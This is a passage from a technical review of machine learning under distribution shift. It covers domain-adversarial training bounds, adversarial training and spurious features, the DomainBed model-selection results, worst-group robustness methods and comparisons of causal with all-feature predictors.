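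A representation hides the domain completely only if it has the same distribution in both domains. Any classifier using it therefore labels the same share q of pictures as giraffes in each domain. Its source error is at least |0.8 − q| and its target error is at least |q − 0.2|, so their sum is at least 0.6. If the classifier makes no source errors, q is 0.8 and it misclassifies at least 60% of the target pictures. The shape detector that the adversary penalized would have made no errors in either domain.

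Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, prove a lower bound that also covers incomplete hiding. Write d_Y for the distance between the label distributions of the two domains and d_Z for the distance between the representations. Both are Jensen–Shannon distances, which range from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap. When d_Y is at least d_Z,

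source error + target error ≥ ½ (d_Y − d_Z)²

The proof has three steps:

1. The classifier computes its predictions from the representation, so the predictions in the two domains are at most d_Z apart.
2. In each domain, the distance between the predicted and the true label distributions is at most the square root of the error.
3. By the triangle inequality, d_Y is at most d_Z plus the two square roots, which rearranges to the bound.

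For the giraffes, d_Y is about 0.53, so complete hiding gives a bound of 0.14. This is much weaker than the 0.6 from direct counting, but it shows how the minimum error grows as the representations become more alike.

When target labels are unavailable, Ganin and Lempitsky suggest judging an adapted network by its error on the source domain, which should be low, and the domain classifier's error, which should be high. In their experiments, these measures were good indicators of whether adaptation had worked. In the giraffe example, however, both errors could be ideal while the network misclassified most target pictures.

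*Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) calls methods that combine invariant representations with a low source error "fundamentally flawed" when label distributions differ. Zhao and colleagues recommend aligning the label distributions too. In the example, weighting each source giraffe by 0.25 and each source horse by 4 would make the proportions match, so the shape would no longer reveal the domain. To choose these weights, the engineer would first have to estimate how common giraffes are in the unlabelled target pictures.

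### Equal proportions are not enough

The domain adversary can also leave a spurious feature alone. Take a version of Colored MNIST in which the colour agrees with the label 90% of the time in the source and 10% in the target. The two labels are equally common, so half the digits are red in both domains:

| Representation | Domain classifier's best accuracy | Label accuracy, source | Label accuracy, target |
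|---|---|---|---|
| Colour only | 50% | 90% | 10% |
| Shape only | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| Both | 70% | 90% | 10% |

Colour alone carries no information about the domain. Its relation to the label differs between domains, but the domain classifier isn't given the label. If the representation contains both cues, the domain classifier can use whether they agree, which they do 70% of the time in the source and 30% in the target. Adversarial training therefore pushes the network to drop one cue, and training on the source labels favours keeping the colour.

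Zhao and colleagues give a geometric example of the same failure. Source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, with label 1 above −0.5. Target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, with label 1 below 1.5. A classifier that predicts 1 between −0.5 and 1.5 is correct on both domains. Suppose the representation adds 1 to the source inputs and subtracts 1 from the target inputs. Both domains then fill the interval from 0 to 1 with opposite labels, so any classifier is wrong about each value in exactly one domain. The source and target error rates therefore always add up to 1, even though the label proportions are equal and the lower bound is zero.

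Zhao and colleagues also trained domain-adversarial networks on the digit datasets MNIST, SVHN and USPS. Target accuracy rose in fewer than ten iterations and then gradually declined, while source training accuracy kept rising. The digit frequencies differ between these datasets, so the decline is consistent with the bound. But the network could also have matched the wrong digits with each other, as in the geometric example, and the four training curves do not distinguish the two explanations.

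### Predictive features that a small change can reverse

Adversarial training on inputs began as a defence against adversarial examples, which are pictures with changes too small for a person to notice that make a classifier give the wrong answer. The adversary chooses a change δ for each training picture:

minimize over θ: average of [ max over allowed δ of loss(θ; x + δ, y) ]

The adversary can change each input by at most ε, and the effect of adversarial training depends on how that change is measured. An ℓ∞ limit applies to each number in the input separately, so the adversary can change all of them by ε at once. An ℓ2 limit applies to the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so a larger change to one number leaves less for the others.

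Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that many adversarial examples work because networks rely on predictive but fragile features. Let the label y be +1 or −1, and scale each feature f to have mean 0 and variance 1. Then

usefulness = average of y × f(x)

robust usefulness = average of [ min over allowed δ of y × f(x + δ) ]

A useful feature is non-robust if an adversary can make its average relation to the label negative. For example, suppose a faint texture has the value 0.1 for giraffes and −0.1 for horses, while a neck detector has the values 1 and −1. Both predict the label perfectly, so after scaling, both have a usefulness of 1. An adversary that can change each unscaled value by 0.2 can reverse the texture's sign, which gives it a robust usefulness of −1, while the neck detector's robust usefulness is still 0.8.

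Ilyas and colleagues tested whether real datasets contain such features by slightly altering CIFAR-10 photographs so that an ordinary network assigned them to a different class, such as "cat" for a dog. They relabelled each photograph with that class, so the new dataset looks mislabelled to a person. A network trained on it still classified the original test photographs well, so the alterations must have contained patterns that also predict the labels of ordinary photographs.

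In another experiment, they built a dataset that kept mainly the features used by an adversarially trained network. For each training picture, they took an unrelated picture and adjusted its pixels until the network's internal representations of the two were similar. A classifier trained normally on the adjusted pictures had good accuracy and considerable resistance to adversarial attacks. When they repeated the procedure with the features of a normally trained network, the resulting classifier was accurate but had almost no resistance.

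Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that fragile features do not explain every adversarial example. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) uses the term "adversarial bugs" for attacks that exploit blind spots in one model's weights rather than fragile features.

A fragile feature may be causal. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) distinguishes fragile features that are artifacts of a dataset from those that are entangled with robust ones. A hairline fracture may alter only a few faint pixels of an X-ray, but it is what a radiologist looks for, and training on perturbed inputs would discourage a network from using it. The same training may leave a network relying on a spurious feature such as a wide stretch of grass in the background, which survives small changes to each pixel.

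### Why the background becomes more attractive

*Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) shows that adversarial training can increase reliance on spurious features. In a linear model, an attack of size at most ε can shift the output by at most ε times a norm of the weights. That norm is the ℓ2 norm if the attack is limited in ℓ2, and the sum of the absolute weights if it is limited in ℓ∞.

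Suppose the core feature and the background both equal the label, and the classifier's output must also equal it:

| Weights on core and background | Largest shift, ℓ2 | Largest shift, ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | ε | ε |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.71ε | ε |
| 0.5 and 0.17, with the background scaled up threefold | 0.53ε | 0.67ε |

Under an ℓ2 limit, a model that uses the background as well as the object forces the adversary to split its perturbation between the two. An ℓ∞ adversary can change both features by the full allowed amount, so using the background offers protection only if its scale is larger than the object's. A feature with a larger scale needs only a small weight, so a small perturbation to it barely changes the model's output.

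Moayeri and colleagues make this precise for regression with Gaussian features, where the label depends only on the core features. If σ² is the ordinary expected squared error and c = √(2/π) ≈ 0.80, the adversarial loss is

(1 − c²) σ² + (cσ + ε × norm of the weights)²

An ℓ2 adversary therefore acts much like the penalty in Bombari and Mondelli's ridge regression. In the earlier ridge example, where the two features have a correlation of 0.8, an ℓ2 adversary with ε ≈ 0.87 gives the same weights as the ridge penalty if the label noise has variance 0.01. An ℓ∞ adversary leaves the background's weight at zero unless the background's scale is more than 1.25 times the core feature's.

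The theory assumes that core and spurious features occupy separate parts of the input. This assumption fits an image of a bird in front of a forest better than an image of an animal whose own colour is the spurious feature.

Moayeri and colleagues also showed that a spurious feature can make a network harder to attack. They tinted CIFAR-10 photographs so that five classes were usually reddish and the other five usually greenish. Ordinary networks trained on data with a stronger correlation between tint and class were more accurate under attack, as long as the test data had the same correlation. The gain in accuracy under attack was up to four times the gain without an attack.

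### What happened on photographs

For their main experiments, Moayeri and colleagues compared 20 adversarially trained ResNets with ordinary ones. Two architectures, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, had each been through ImageNet training with ten perturbation limits:

- ℓ2: 0.25, 0.5, 1, 3 and 5
- ℓ∞: 0.5/255, 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255

An ℓ2 change of 5, spread evenly over a standard 224-by-224 colour image with pixel values from 0 to 1, alters each value by only about 3/255.

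On ImageNet-9, which groups ImageNet pictures into nine broad classes, the researchers measured how much accuracy fell when the new background came from a random class instead of the object's own class. On Waterbirds, they froze each network, trained a new last layer on the usual training set, and compared accuracy on matching and mismatched backgrounds. These are the shares of adversarially trained networks with a larger gap than the ordinary network of the same architecture:

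| Test | ℓ2 training | ℓ∞ training |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-9 | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Waterbirds | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

The gaps mostly grew with ε. On ImageNet-9, random backgrounds caused a relative drop in accuracy of 9.7% for the ordinary ResNet-50 and 18.9% for the ResNet-50 adversarially trained with an ℓ2 limit of ε = 5. The adversarially trained network was also less accurate on ImageNet, at 56.1% compared with 75.8% for the ordinary one.

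The Waterbirds comparison pools the two minority groups, so it does not give worst-group accuracy. It also does not show why the gap grew. The new last layer was trained on data in which 95% of the backgrounds matched the bird, so the background was a strong predictor of the label. If adversarial training had weakened fine details such as beak shape, the layer would rely on the background even more. Refitting it on balanced groups, as Kirichenko and colleagues did, would show how much information about the bird remained.

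Two further datasets helped separate background reliance from the general loss of accuracy. ImageNet-C adds noise, blur and similar damage to whole pictures, which leaves the correlation between object and background intact. ObjectNet shows household objects in unusual positions and places. Relative to their ImageNet accuracy, the adversarially trained networks did about as well as ordinary ones on ImageNet-C but worse on ObjectNet. Moayeri and colleagues attribute the difference to ObjectNet breaking spurious correlations. However, ObjectNet also changes the objects' rotation and viewpoint, so poorer shape recognition could explain some of the drop.

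### When small perturbations help

Some ℓ∞-trained versions of a wider ResNet-50 had smaller background gaps than the normally trained one. Moayeri and colleagues note that a less accurate network can have a smaller gap because it has less accuracy to lose. They also note that their theory explains how an ℓ∞-trained network can ignore a spurious feature, but not how ℓ∞ training could reduce existing reliance on one.

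Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, identify conditions under which adversarial training reduces reliance on spurious features. To keep the mathematics manageable, they replace adversarial training with a two-stage procedure in which they fit a linear classifier to clean data, perturb every training example against it, and fit a second classifier to the perturbed data. The result depends on how often the spurious feature matches the label and on how separable each feature is, meaning how far apart its values for the two labels are relative to its noise.

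Suppose each feature has noise with variance 1, and the background matches the label in 95% of training examples. The core feature averages 2 for one label and −2 for the other, while the background averages 1 and −1. In the second row, these sizes are swapped. The ℓ∞ limit is 0.5, which is deliberately large, and the ℓ2 limit is √2 times that, following Wang and colleagues' scaling. Their procedure then gives these worst-group accuracies on clean test data:

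| Core average | Background average | Clean training | After ℓ∞ perturbation | After ℓ2 perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±2 | ±1 | 94.1% | 95.9% | 93.0% |
| ±1 | ±2 | 28.0% | 5.9% | 5.5% |

An ℓ∞ perturbation moves both features by 0.5 towards the wrong label. In the first row, this removes a quarter of the core feature's average but half of the background feature's average in the majority examples, so the second classifier relies less on the background. In the second row, the core feature loses a larger share of its average than the background does. An ℓ2 perturbation acts mostly on the feature with the larger weight, which is the core feature in the first row.

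Wang and colleagues also found that ℓ∞ perturbations could help across a broad range of separabilities when the spurious correlation was moderate. ℓ2 perturbations mostly hurt. They saw similar patterns with full adversarial training, which generates new perturbations at every step.

Wang and colleagues ran these experiments with linear classifiers on artificial data with two features, and measured accuracy averaged over balanced groups. They used artificial data because it is hard to measure how separable features are in real photographs. An engineer with giraffe pictures would therefore struggle to predict whether ℓ∞ training will make the network rely more on the neck or on the grass.

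## Do these methods beat ordinary training on unseen domains and groups?

In a large 2020 comparison, domain generalization methods performed almost no better on unseen domains than carefully tuned ordinary training (empirical risk minimization, or ERM). Researchers who know the spurious feature and can label the groups report gains of tens of percentage points in accuracy on the worst-performing group. Both results depend heavily on how researchers choose each method's settings.

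### Choosing the settings

Gradient descent finds a network's weights, but engineers have to choose the learning rate, the strength of any penalty and when to stop training. They usually train several versions and keep the one with the highest accuracy on validation data, which are labelled examples left out of training. In ordinary supervised learning, the validation and test data come from the same source, but in domain generalization they come from different domains, so the version that does best on the validation data may not do best on the test data.

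Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compare three procedures:

- Training-domain validation: set aside part of every training domain, pool these parts, and keep the version with the highest accuracy on them.
- Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation: train without one of the training domains, measure accuracy on it, and repeat for each training domain. Then retrain on all of them with the settings that had the best average.
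- Test-domain validation: keep the version with the highest accuracy on held-out data from the test domain.

A real user could not follow the third procedure, because by definition they have no labelled examples from the test domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call it an oracle and don't consider it a valid way to benchmark methods. They include it to see how much choosing better settings might help, and they limit each algorithm to 20 tries with no early stopping.

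On Colored MNIST, the model-selection procedure can decide the result. On validation data from the usual two training domains, a network that relies on colour scores 85% and one that relies on shape scores 75%. Training-domain validation therefore selects the colour network, even if the method learns shape under some settings. The colour network then scores 10% on the test. Validating on a held-out training domain doesn't help, because colour still predicts 80% or 90% of the labels there.

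Results also depend on the pretrained network. In Lv and colleagues' experiments on PACS, ordinary training (ERM) scored about four points higher with a ResNet-50 than with a ResNet-18. On Office-Home, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz got 67.5% from ERM with a ResNet-50, slightly more than CIRL's 67.12% with a ResNet-18. Readers comparing results across papers can easily mistake a gain from a larger network for a gain from the method.

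### DomainBed

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built a shared testbed, DomainBed, to remove these differences. Its first version has seven datasets, including Colored MNIST, PACS and Office-Home, and nine algorithms. The algorithms include ERM, invariant risk minimization (IRM), the domain adversary of Ganin and colleagues, and Group DRO with domains in place of groups. They also include CORAL and MMD, which are designed to make the representations of different domains statistically alike without an adversary.

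For each algorithm and test domain, the researchers tried 20 random combinations of settings. They then repeated the whole study twice more with new settings, starting weights and data splits, and trained 45,900 networks in total. All algorithms used the same ResNet-50 and the same random crops, flips and colour changes, except on the two digit datasets, where they used a smaller network and unaltered images. The average accuracies over the seven datasets were:

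| Procedure for choosing settings | ERM | IRM | Group DRO | Domain adversary | Best of the other eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | 67.0% | 66.0% | 65.5% | 66.4% | 67.2% (CORAL) |
| Leave-one-domain-out | 63.8% | 62.9% | 61.8% | 61.2% | 64.7% (MMD) |
| Test-domain validation | 68.9% | 69.2% | 68.4% | 68.2% | 69.4% (MMD) |

No algorithm beat ERM by more than one point under any of the procedures. ERM also beat the best earlier results that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found in the literature, scoring 85.7% against 84.5% on PACS and 67.5% against 65.5% on Office-Home. They attribute this mainly to the larger network, strong data augmentation and careful tuning. They acknowledge that earlier methods might improve with the same techniques, but the eight they tested gained little or nothing over ERM when ERM used those techniques too.

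*Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) objects that DomainBed may understate what these methods can do. If the validation data contain the same spurious correlation as the training data, the highest-scoring version of a model may be the one that relies most on that correlation. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method without a way to choose its settings is incomplete, which seems right for anyone who has to use one. But the objection raises the separate question of whether the methods learn better features that model selection then discards.

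The results with test-domain validation help to answer it. On Colored MNIST, the objection is correct:

| Procedure for choosing settings | ERM, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Leave-one-domain-out | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Test-domain validation | 58.5% | 70.2% |

On Colored MNIST, IRM beats ERM by almost 12 points, but only when the researchers choose the settings on the test domain. With settings chosen the same way, IRM trails ERM by an average of 1.8 points on the other six datasets, so poorly chosen settings cannot explain its lack of advantage there. Its small average lead across all seven datasets comes entirely from Colored MNIST.

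The Colored MNIST averages can also mislead, because each of the three domains is used in turn as the test domain and accuracy differs widely between them. When the domain with the reversed colour is one of the two training domains, colour agrees with about half of the pooled labels, so ERM has to use shape, which can predict 75% of labels. When the reversed domain is the test domain, ERM relies on colour and should score about 10%. The mean of 75%, 75% and 10% is 53%, close to the reported 52.0%.

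Leave-one-domain-out gives even lower scores, probably because it favours poor settings when one training domain has the reversed colour. A network trained on either domain alone learns its colour rule and gets most of the other domain wrong. Settings under which the network learns almost nothing, and guesses at 50%, therefore score higher on the held-out training domain than settings under which it learns well.

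One possible reason nothing beat ERM on the remaining datasets is that their training domains contain no strong spurious feature that reverses in the test, so methods for removing such features had little to remove. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that, outside Colored MNIST, changing the domain changes how the images look but probably not how the true label depends on the image. For example, the correct label for a sketch of a giraffe is still "giraffe". They also question whether the datasets are realistic, since someone who wanted to classify cartoons could label a few cartoons.

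The DomainBed results don't directly test CIRL, which came later, or any of the other mask methods. Tao and colleagues include CIRL in their 2025 comparison, but their averages for it are identical to those of Lv and colleagues on PACS with both networks and on Office-Home. They seem to have copied the scores instead of running CIRL again, so the agreement between the two papers is not independent confirmation. Their ResNet-50 table also gives another method, DDAIG, an average of 84.08%, the figure Lv and colleagues reported for ordinary training, so one of the rows may be mislabeled.

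CIRL's reported lead over ordinary training on PACS is about six points, much larger than the differences in DomainBed. The mask adds only 0.9 points of that lead, which could disappear in a repeat, since standard errors on PACS in DomainBed ranged from 0.2 to 1.5 points with training-domain validation. Self-challenging, which mutes the features a network uses most, has a similarly small gain in one of Tao and colleagues' tables. When trained on one PACS domain and tested on the other three, it scores 61.8%, compared with 60.7% for ERM.

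### When researchers know the groups

The gains are much larger on Waterbirds and CelebA. Jo and colleagues report these worst-group accuracies on the standard data:

| Method | Group labels in training | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 62.6% | 47.7% |
| Just Train Twice | No | 83.8% | 81.5% |
| Group DRO | Yes | 90.6% | 89.3% |

Just Train Twice trains an ordinary network, then trains a second one with extra weight on the examples the first got wrong. Those examples tend to come from minority groups, so the method doesn't need group labels during training.

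Jo and colleagues still use group labels for tuning. They follow the common practice of choosing settings by worst-group accuracy on validation images, so someone must label the background or gender in those images. Worst-group accuracy shows how well each version of a method does when the spurious correlation breaks, which training-domain validation in DomainBed does not. The test is also easier than DomainBed's in one respect, because it contains the same groups as the training data in different proportions.

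The size of the gain depends on how well researchers tune the ordinary network. Puli and colleagues tuned ordinary training for worst-group accuracy and got 72.8% on CelebA. Just Train Twice beats that result by about 9 points, rather than 34. The comparison is only approximate because it crosses two papers, but it suggests that much of the apparent advantage comes from tuning.

Results on broader benchmarks are less clear. According to Delzer and Bender, standardized comparisons, including WILDS and the subpopulation-shift study by Yang and colleagues, have often produced mixed results, and ERM has sometimes matched or beaten newer methods. FeAT's gains on WILDS, at most a point and a half, fit this pattern.

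Worst-group accuracy can also be too optimistic, because it averages over everyone in the group. Jo and colleagues tested this by changing how the minority images were split between the training and test sets. On CelebA, none of the blond men in the training set wore glasses, while all of those in the test set did. On Waterbirds, the waterbirds on land backgrounds were waterfowl in the training set and seabirds in the test set.

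| Method | CelebA, standard | CelebA, glasses only in test | Waterbirds, standard | Waterbirds, seabirds only in test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 89.3% | 59.8% | 90.6% | 91.7% |
| LISA | 89.3% | 60.6% | 89.2% | 79.1% |
| DFR, refit on training images | 80.7% | 50.3% | 90.2% | 89.2% |
| Jo and colleagues' method | 90.4% | 72.1% | 90.8% | 93.7% |

LISA trains on blends of pairs of images. Jo and colleagues' method extends Group DRO with a second adversary. This adversary makes small changes to each image's representation, and the changes can be larger in smaller groups.

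On CelebA, every method lost 18 to 31 points. Group DRO's apparent improvement on Waterbirds comes from three species that the standard dataset mislabels as waterbirds. With corrected labels, it scored 94.1% on the standard test, so it lost 2.4 points under the shift.

Jo and colleagues didn't test ERM on the changed data, so these results don't show whether the robust methods lose their advantage over it. Blond men with glasses may simply be harder to classify. The results do show that group labels protect against the labelled spurious feature but not necessarily against other differences within the group.

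### Eight minority images for training and two for validation

Delzer and Bender's study from April 2026 asks what happens when data are scarce and the spurious correlation is very strong, as they often are in medicine. They used five datasets:

| Dataset | Task | Spurious feature |
|---|---|---|
| Squares | Is the small red square dark or bright? | Brightness of the background |
| CelebA Smiling | Is the person smiling? | Opacity of an added watermark |
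| CelebA Blond | Is the person blond? | Gender |
| Camelyon17 | Does the tissue contain breast cancer metastases? | Colour tint, which differs between two hospitals |
| Follicles | Is the ovarian follicle primordial or growing? | Size of the follicle |

They made two 1,000-image versions of each of the first four datasets. In the symmetric version, 98% of one class has one value of the spurious feature and 98% of the other class has the opposite value, so two groups have 490 images each and two have 10 each. In the asymmetric version, the spurious feature is split evenly in one class and 98 to 2 in the other, which leaves one group of 10. The 10 images in a minority group are split into eight for training and two for validation. They left Follicles with its 1,507 images and natural imbalance, with 117 images in the smallest group. The test sets for the other four datasets were much larger,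 with at least 165 images in every group.

Delzer and Bender trained one ResNet-18 with ERM from random weights on each of the nine versions, then applied five methods to correct each network. Two were deep feature reweighting (DFR) and Group DRO, which they applied to the trained network instead of training from the start. The other three begin with an explanation of what the network relies on.

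P-ClArC looks for a direction v in the network's activations that corresponds to the spurious feature, by comparing images of the same class with and without it. With v scaled to length 1, it replaces an image's activations h with

h′ = h − (h · v) v + (z · v) v

where z is the average activation vector of images without the feature. This is the concept ablation described earlier, except that it sets the component along v to a typical value instead of zero. RR-ClArC leaves the activations alone and trains the network to respond less to this direction:

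loss = ordinary loss + λ × (gradient of the output with respect to h · v)²

Counterfactual knowledge distillation, or CFKD, adds new images to the training set:

1. A generative model changes an image as little as possible until the biased network changes its answer.
2. A teacher, who in practice would be a human expert, judges whether the correct label has changed.
3. If it hasn't, the program adds the changed image to the training set with its original label.
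4. The network's last layer trains further on the enlarged set.

Suppose the network changes its answer from "not smiling" to "smiling" when the watermark becomes bolder. The teacher sees that the person still isn't smiling, so the new image becomes an example of an unsmiling face with a bold watermark. CFKD can produce many such images, which belong to the minority group.

The main results are average group accuracies, the mean of the accuracies in the four groups. DFR, Group DRO and the two ClArC methods had the true group labels here:

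| Dataset version | Uncorrected | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1% | 94.5% | 79.6% | 78.6% | 61.3% | 52.1% |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1% | 91.5% | 92.4% | 85.2% | 77.1% | 73.9% |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3% | 79.6% | 68.7% | 65.9% | 56.3% | 57.5% |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4% | 86.6% | 80.5% | 65.6% | 64.0% | 58.2% |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7% | 79.1% | 74.5% | 74.4% | 73.0% | 73.1% |
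| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2% | 87.2% | 78.6% | 77.1% | 77.2% | 76.9% |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3% | 78.7% | 81.3% | 72.1% | 72.6% | 63.2% |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4% | 75.4% | 75.1% | 81.5% | 81.0% | 81.8% |
| Follicles | 72.5% | 83.9% | 79.8% | 76.6% | 79.2% | 82.7% |
| Mean of the nine | 64.7% | 84.1% | 78.9% | 75.2% | 71.3% | 68.8% |

CFKD did best on six of the nine versions and second best on two. It didn't help on the asymmetric version of Camelyon17, and Delzer and Bender could not find out why, since judging the altered tissue images takes expertise in pathology. Its lead is smaller in worst-group accuracy, where it is best on four versions and averages 63.4% over the nine, compared with 60.5% for RR-ClArC, 48.4% for Group DRO, 35.8% for DFR and 22.3% for the uncorrected networks.

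CFKD also had access to more information than the other methods. The researchers replaced the human expert with a network trained on a balanced version of the data, so this teacher had learned from many more minority examples than the other methods had. An expert might know as much, but the comparison still partly reflects the difference in information. Delzer and Bender have both co-written papers on CFKD, so confirmation from another group would be useful.

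The conditions were unusually bad for DFR. Kirichenko and colleagues refitted the last layer on held-out images, but this study had none to spare, and on most versions the balanced set consisted of 32 training images. The network usually classified all of them correctly already, so the loss was close to zero and the last layer barely changed. On Follicles, where the balanced set had 372 images and the network classified only 81.6% of them correctly, DFR raised average group accuracy by ten points. The networks also weren't pretrained, and DFR had done poorly on Waterbirds without pretraining. The results are consistent with DFR's earlier success and show how much it depended on pretrained features and spare minority images.

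### Why two validation images are too few

Delzer and Bender chose the settings for these four methods by average group accuracy on the validation images. When a minority group has two images, misclassifying one lowers the group's accuracy by 50 points and the average by 12.5 points. Misclassifying a majority image lowers the average by about a quarter of a point.

To see what this does to a search, suppose that a version gets minority images right half the time. In the symmetric datasets there are four minority validation images, and it classifies all four correctly with probability 1/16. If an engineer tries 20 such versions and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one has a perfect minority score is

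1 − (15/16)²⁰ ≈ 0.72

A much better version that gets 90% of minority images right scores perfectly only 66% of the time. A long search is therefore likely to turn up a poor version that looks at least as good as the best one. Real versions share many of their mistakes, so the exact numbers will differ, but a method with more settings has more chances of a lucky result.

On the asymmetric version of CelebA Blond, P-ClArC worked best on the test set when it modified activations at layer 6, but validation accuracy was highest at layer 1. On Follicles, the chosen version of P-ClArC scored 76.6%, but computing the direction another way would have given 81.1%. RR-ClArC has even more settings, and small changes to them could greatly alter its accuracy. DFR and Group DRO were partly protected because they had few settings to tune. CFKD avoided the two-image problem by using a different score, the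 share of altered images for which the teacher agrees that the label has changed.

In practice the group labels would often be missing too. Delzer and Bender tried to infer them with SpRAy, a technique that clusters images by which parts the network relies on. It worked well only for the background brightness in Squares. On four of the nine versions, including both CelebA Blond versions, they could not get usable labels even by sorting the clusters by hand. On Follicles, RR-ClArC with the inferred labels scored 68.8%, worse than the uncorrected network.

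The study used one network per dataset version, a single architecture and only two-class tasks, so the ranking of the methods could change. The tuning problem is more general because it follows from having two images.

### Does better accuracy in training carry over?

Training-domain validation would be a safe way to choose a model if models that were more accurate on the training domains were also more accurate elsewhere. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) reports that Miller and colleagues (2021) found this pattern, known as "accuracy on the line", across many datasets and shifts. In a plot of each model's accuracy after the shift against its accuracy before, the points lie close to a rising line. Later work found exceptions, and under subpopulation shift the points can follow a curve.

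The pattern would help explain the DomainBed results. If a larger network and better augmentation raise both accuracies together, ordinary improvements to ERM are a good way to improve accuracy on a new domain, and special methods can add little more.

A dataset can contain a harmful spurious feature even when models' accuracies before and after the shift form a rising line. In the earlier example with two cues, a classifier that uses only the causal cue scores 75% before and after the shift, while one that uses the background scores 90% before and 10% after. Models that differ mainly in how much they rely on the background would form a falling line. But if they all rely on the background to about the same extent and some are better at recognizing the animal, the better ones score higher both before and after the shift, which produces a rising line.

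Sanyal and colleagues illustrated this ambiguity with satellite images in which the geographic region was spuriously correlated with the label. They trained more than 400 models from five pretrained architectures, with varying settings and widths. With correct labels, the two accuracies were positively correlated despite the spurious feature. The correlation turned negative when they added label noise with a probability of 0.5 and trained the models to fit every label, right or wrong. When early stopping, a stronger penalty or a smaller width prevented the models from fitting all the noisy labels, the correlation stayed positive but was weaker.

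On Colored MNIST, a small network that fitted all its training labels showed the same change, from a positive correlation at low noise to a negative one at high noise. Sanyal and colleagues conclude that a spurious correlation alone isn't enough to cause this reversal, but they report evidence that it is necessary in these datasets.

Their explanation is that a classifier that memorizes a wrong label has to use something that sets that example apart, so it ends up with small weights on many nuisance features, which are irrelevant to the label. These weights do little damage on data like the training data, but when a shift moves many of the features in an unfavourable direction, the effects can add up to a large change in the output.

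Sanyal and colleagues prove this for a linear classifier under a shift that leaves the causal features alone. Suppose the classifier uses s nuisance features with weights between τ and M in size. Let γ be the average amount by which the shift moves these features against the classifier's answer, counting each in proportion to its weight, and σ the size of the random variation in each. If no example's output is larger than C, the probability that the shift reverses a given answer is at least

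1 − e^(−Γ), where Γ = s (τγ − C/s)² / (2σ²M²)

as long as τγs is at least C. For example, let every weight be 0.1, with γ = 1, σ = 1 and C = 5. The average effect of the shift on the output is −0.1 × s, so it takes 50 nuisance features to cancel an output of 5. At that point the formula guarantees nothing. With 60 features, it guarantees that at least 57% of the answers change, and with 100 it guarantees more than 99.9%. The pushes from the separate features add up in proportion to s, while their random variation grows only with √s.

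The result resembles Puli and colleagues' account of memorized noise, but here more data can reduce accuracy after the shift. If a fixed share of the labels is wrong, a larger dataset contains more wrong labels, and the classifier uses more nuisance features to memorize them. In Sanyal and colleagues' linear simulations with label noise, a larger dataset raised accuracy on data like the training data but lowered it after the shift, so an engineer who measured only the former would see a reason to keep collecting data from the same source.

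## Do causal features predict better after a shift than all features do?

On 16 ordinary tabular datasets, models that used every available feature predicted at least as well in new domains as models that used only causal features. Many of the methods described so far try to make a model rely only on causal features, on the assumption that this improves its predictions in a new domain. In theory, the assumption holds if the shift is large enough.

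### The best worst case

Suppose that a dataset includes every direct cause of the label Y, and that new domains differ from the training data only through interventions on the features. The process that produces Y from its causes then stays the same. Under these assumptions, the predictor that uses the true causal relation has the lowest worst-case loss:

θ_causal = arg min over θ of max over interventions of E[loss(Y, f_θ(X))]

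The earlier regression example, in which a cause C produces Y and Y produces an effect E, shows why. In its first domain, the rule 0.5C + 0.5E has an expected squared error of 0.5, compared with 1 for C alone. If someone then sets E to a fixed value e, which cuts its link to Y, the error of this rule becomes 1.25 + e²/4, or 26.25 at e = 10, while the error of C alone is still 1. Since e can be arbitrarily large, any rule that gives E some weight has an unbounded worst-case error.

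This guarantee doesn't make the causal predictor the best one under a mild shift. In the example with two cues, the best predictor for the training data always follows the background cue, which is right 90% of the time there. Its accuracy in a new domain therefore equals the background cue's accuracy, while the causal cue stays at 75%:

| Background cue right in the new domain | Accuracy using both cues | Accuracy using the causal cue |
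|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 75% |
| 80% | 80% | 75% |
| 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 60% | 60% | 75% |
| 10% | 10% | 75% |

The causal predictor is more accurate only when the background cue is right less than 75% of the time. For cross-entropy loss, the threshold is 74%. When the background is right 80% of the time, the predictor that uses both cues has lost ten points of accuracy and the causal one has lost none, but the predictor that uses both is still more accurate. Minimizing the drop in accuracy between domains is therefore a different goal from maximizing accuracy in the new domain.

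The better choice also depends on whether an engineer cares about average accuracy across domains or accuracy in the worst ones. If the background cue is right 90% of the time in half of the future domains and 70% in the others, the predictor with both cues is more accurate than the causal one on average (80%) but less accurate in the worst domains (70%).

### Sixteen prediction tasks

Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, compared causal features with all features on 16 classification tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Fourteen of the tasks come from TableShift, a benchmark for distribution shift in tables. Most columns have a plain meaning, such as age or education, so the researchers could consult existing research on what influences what. They sorted the features into overlapping sets:

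- Causal features almost certainly influence the label, and it is hard to argue that the label influences them.
- Arguably causal features include all the causal ones, those that plausibly influence the label, and those that influence it but may also be influenced by it.
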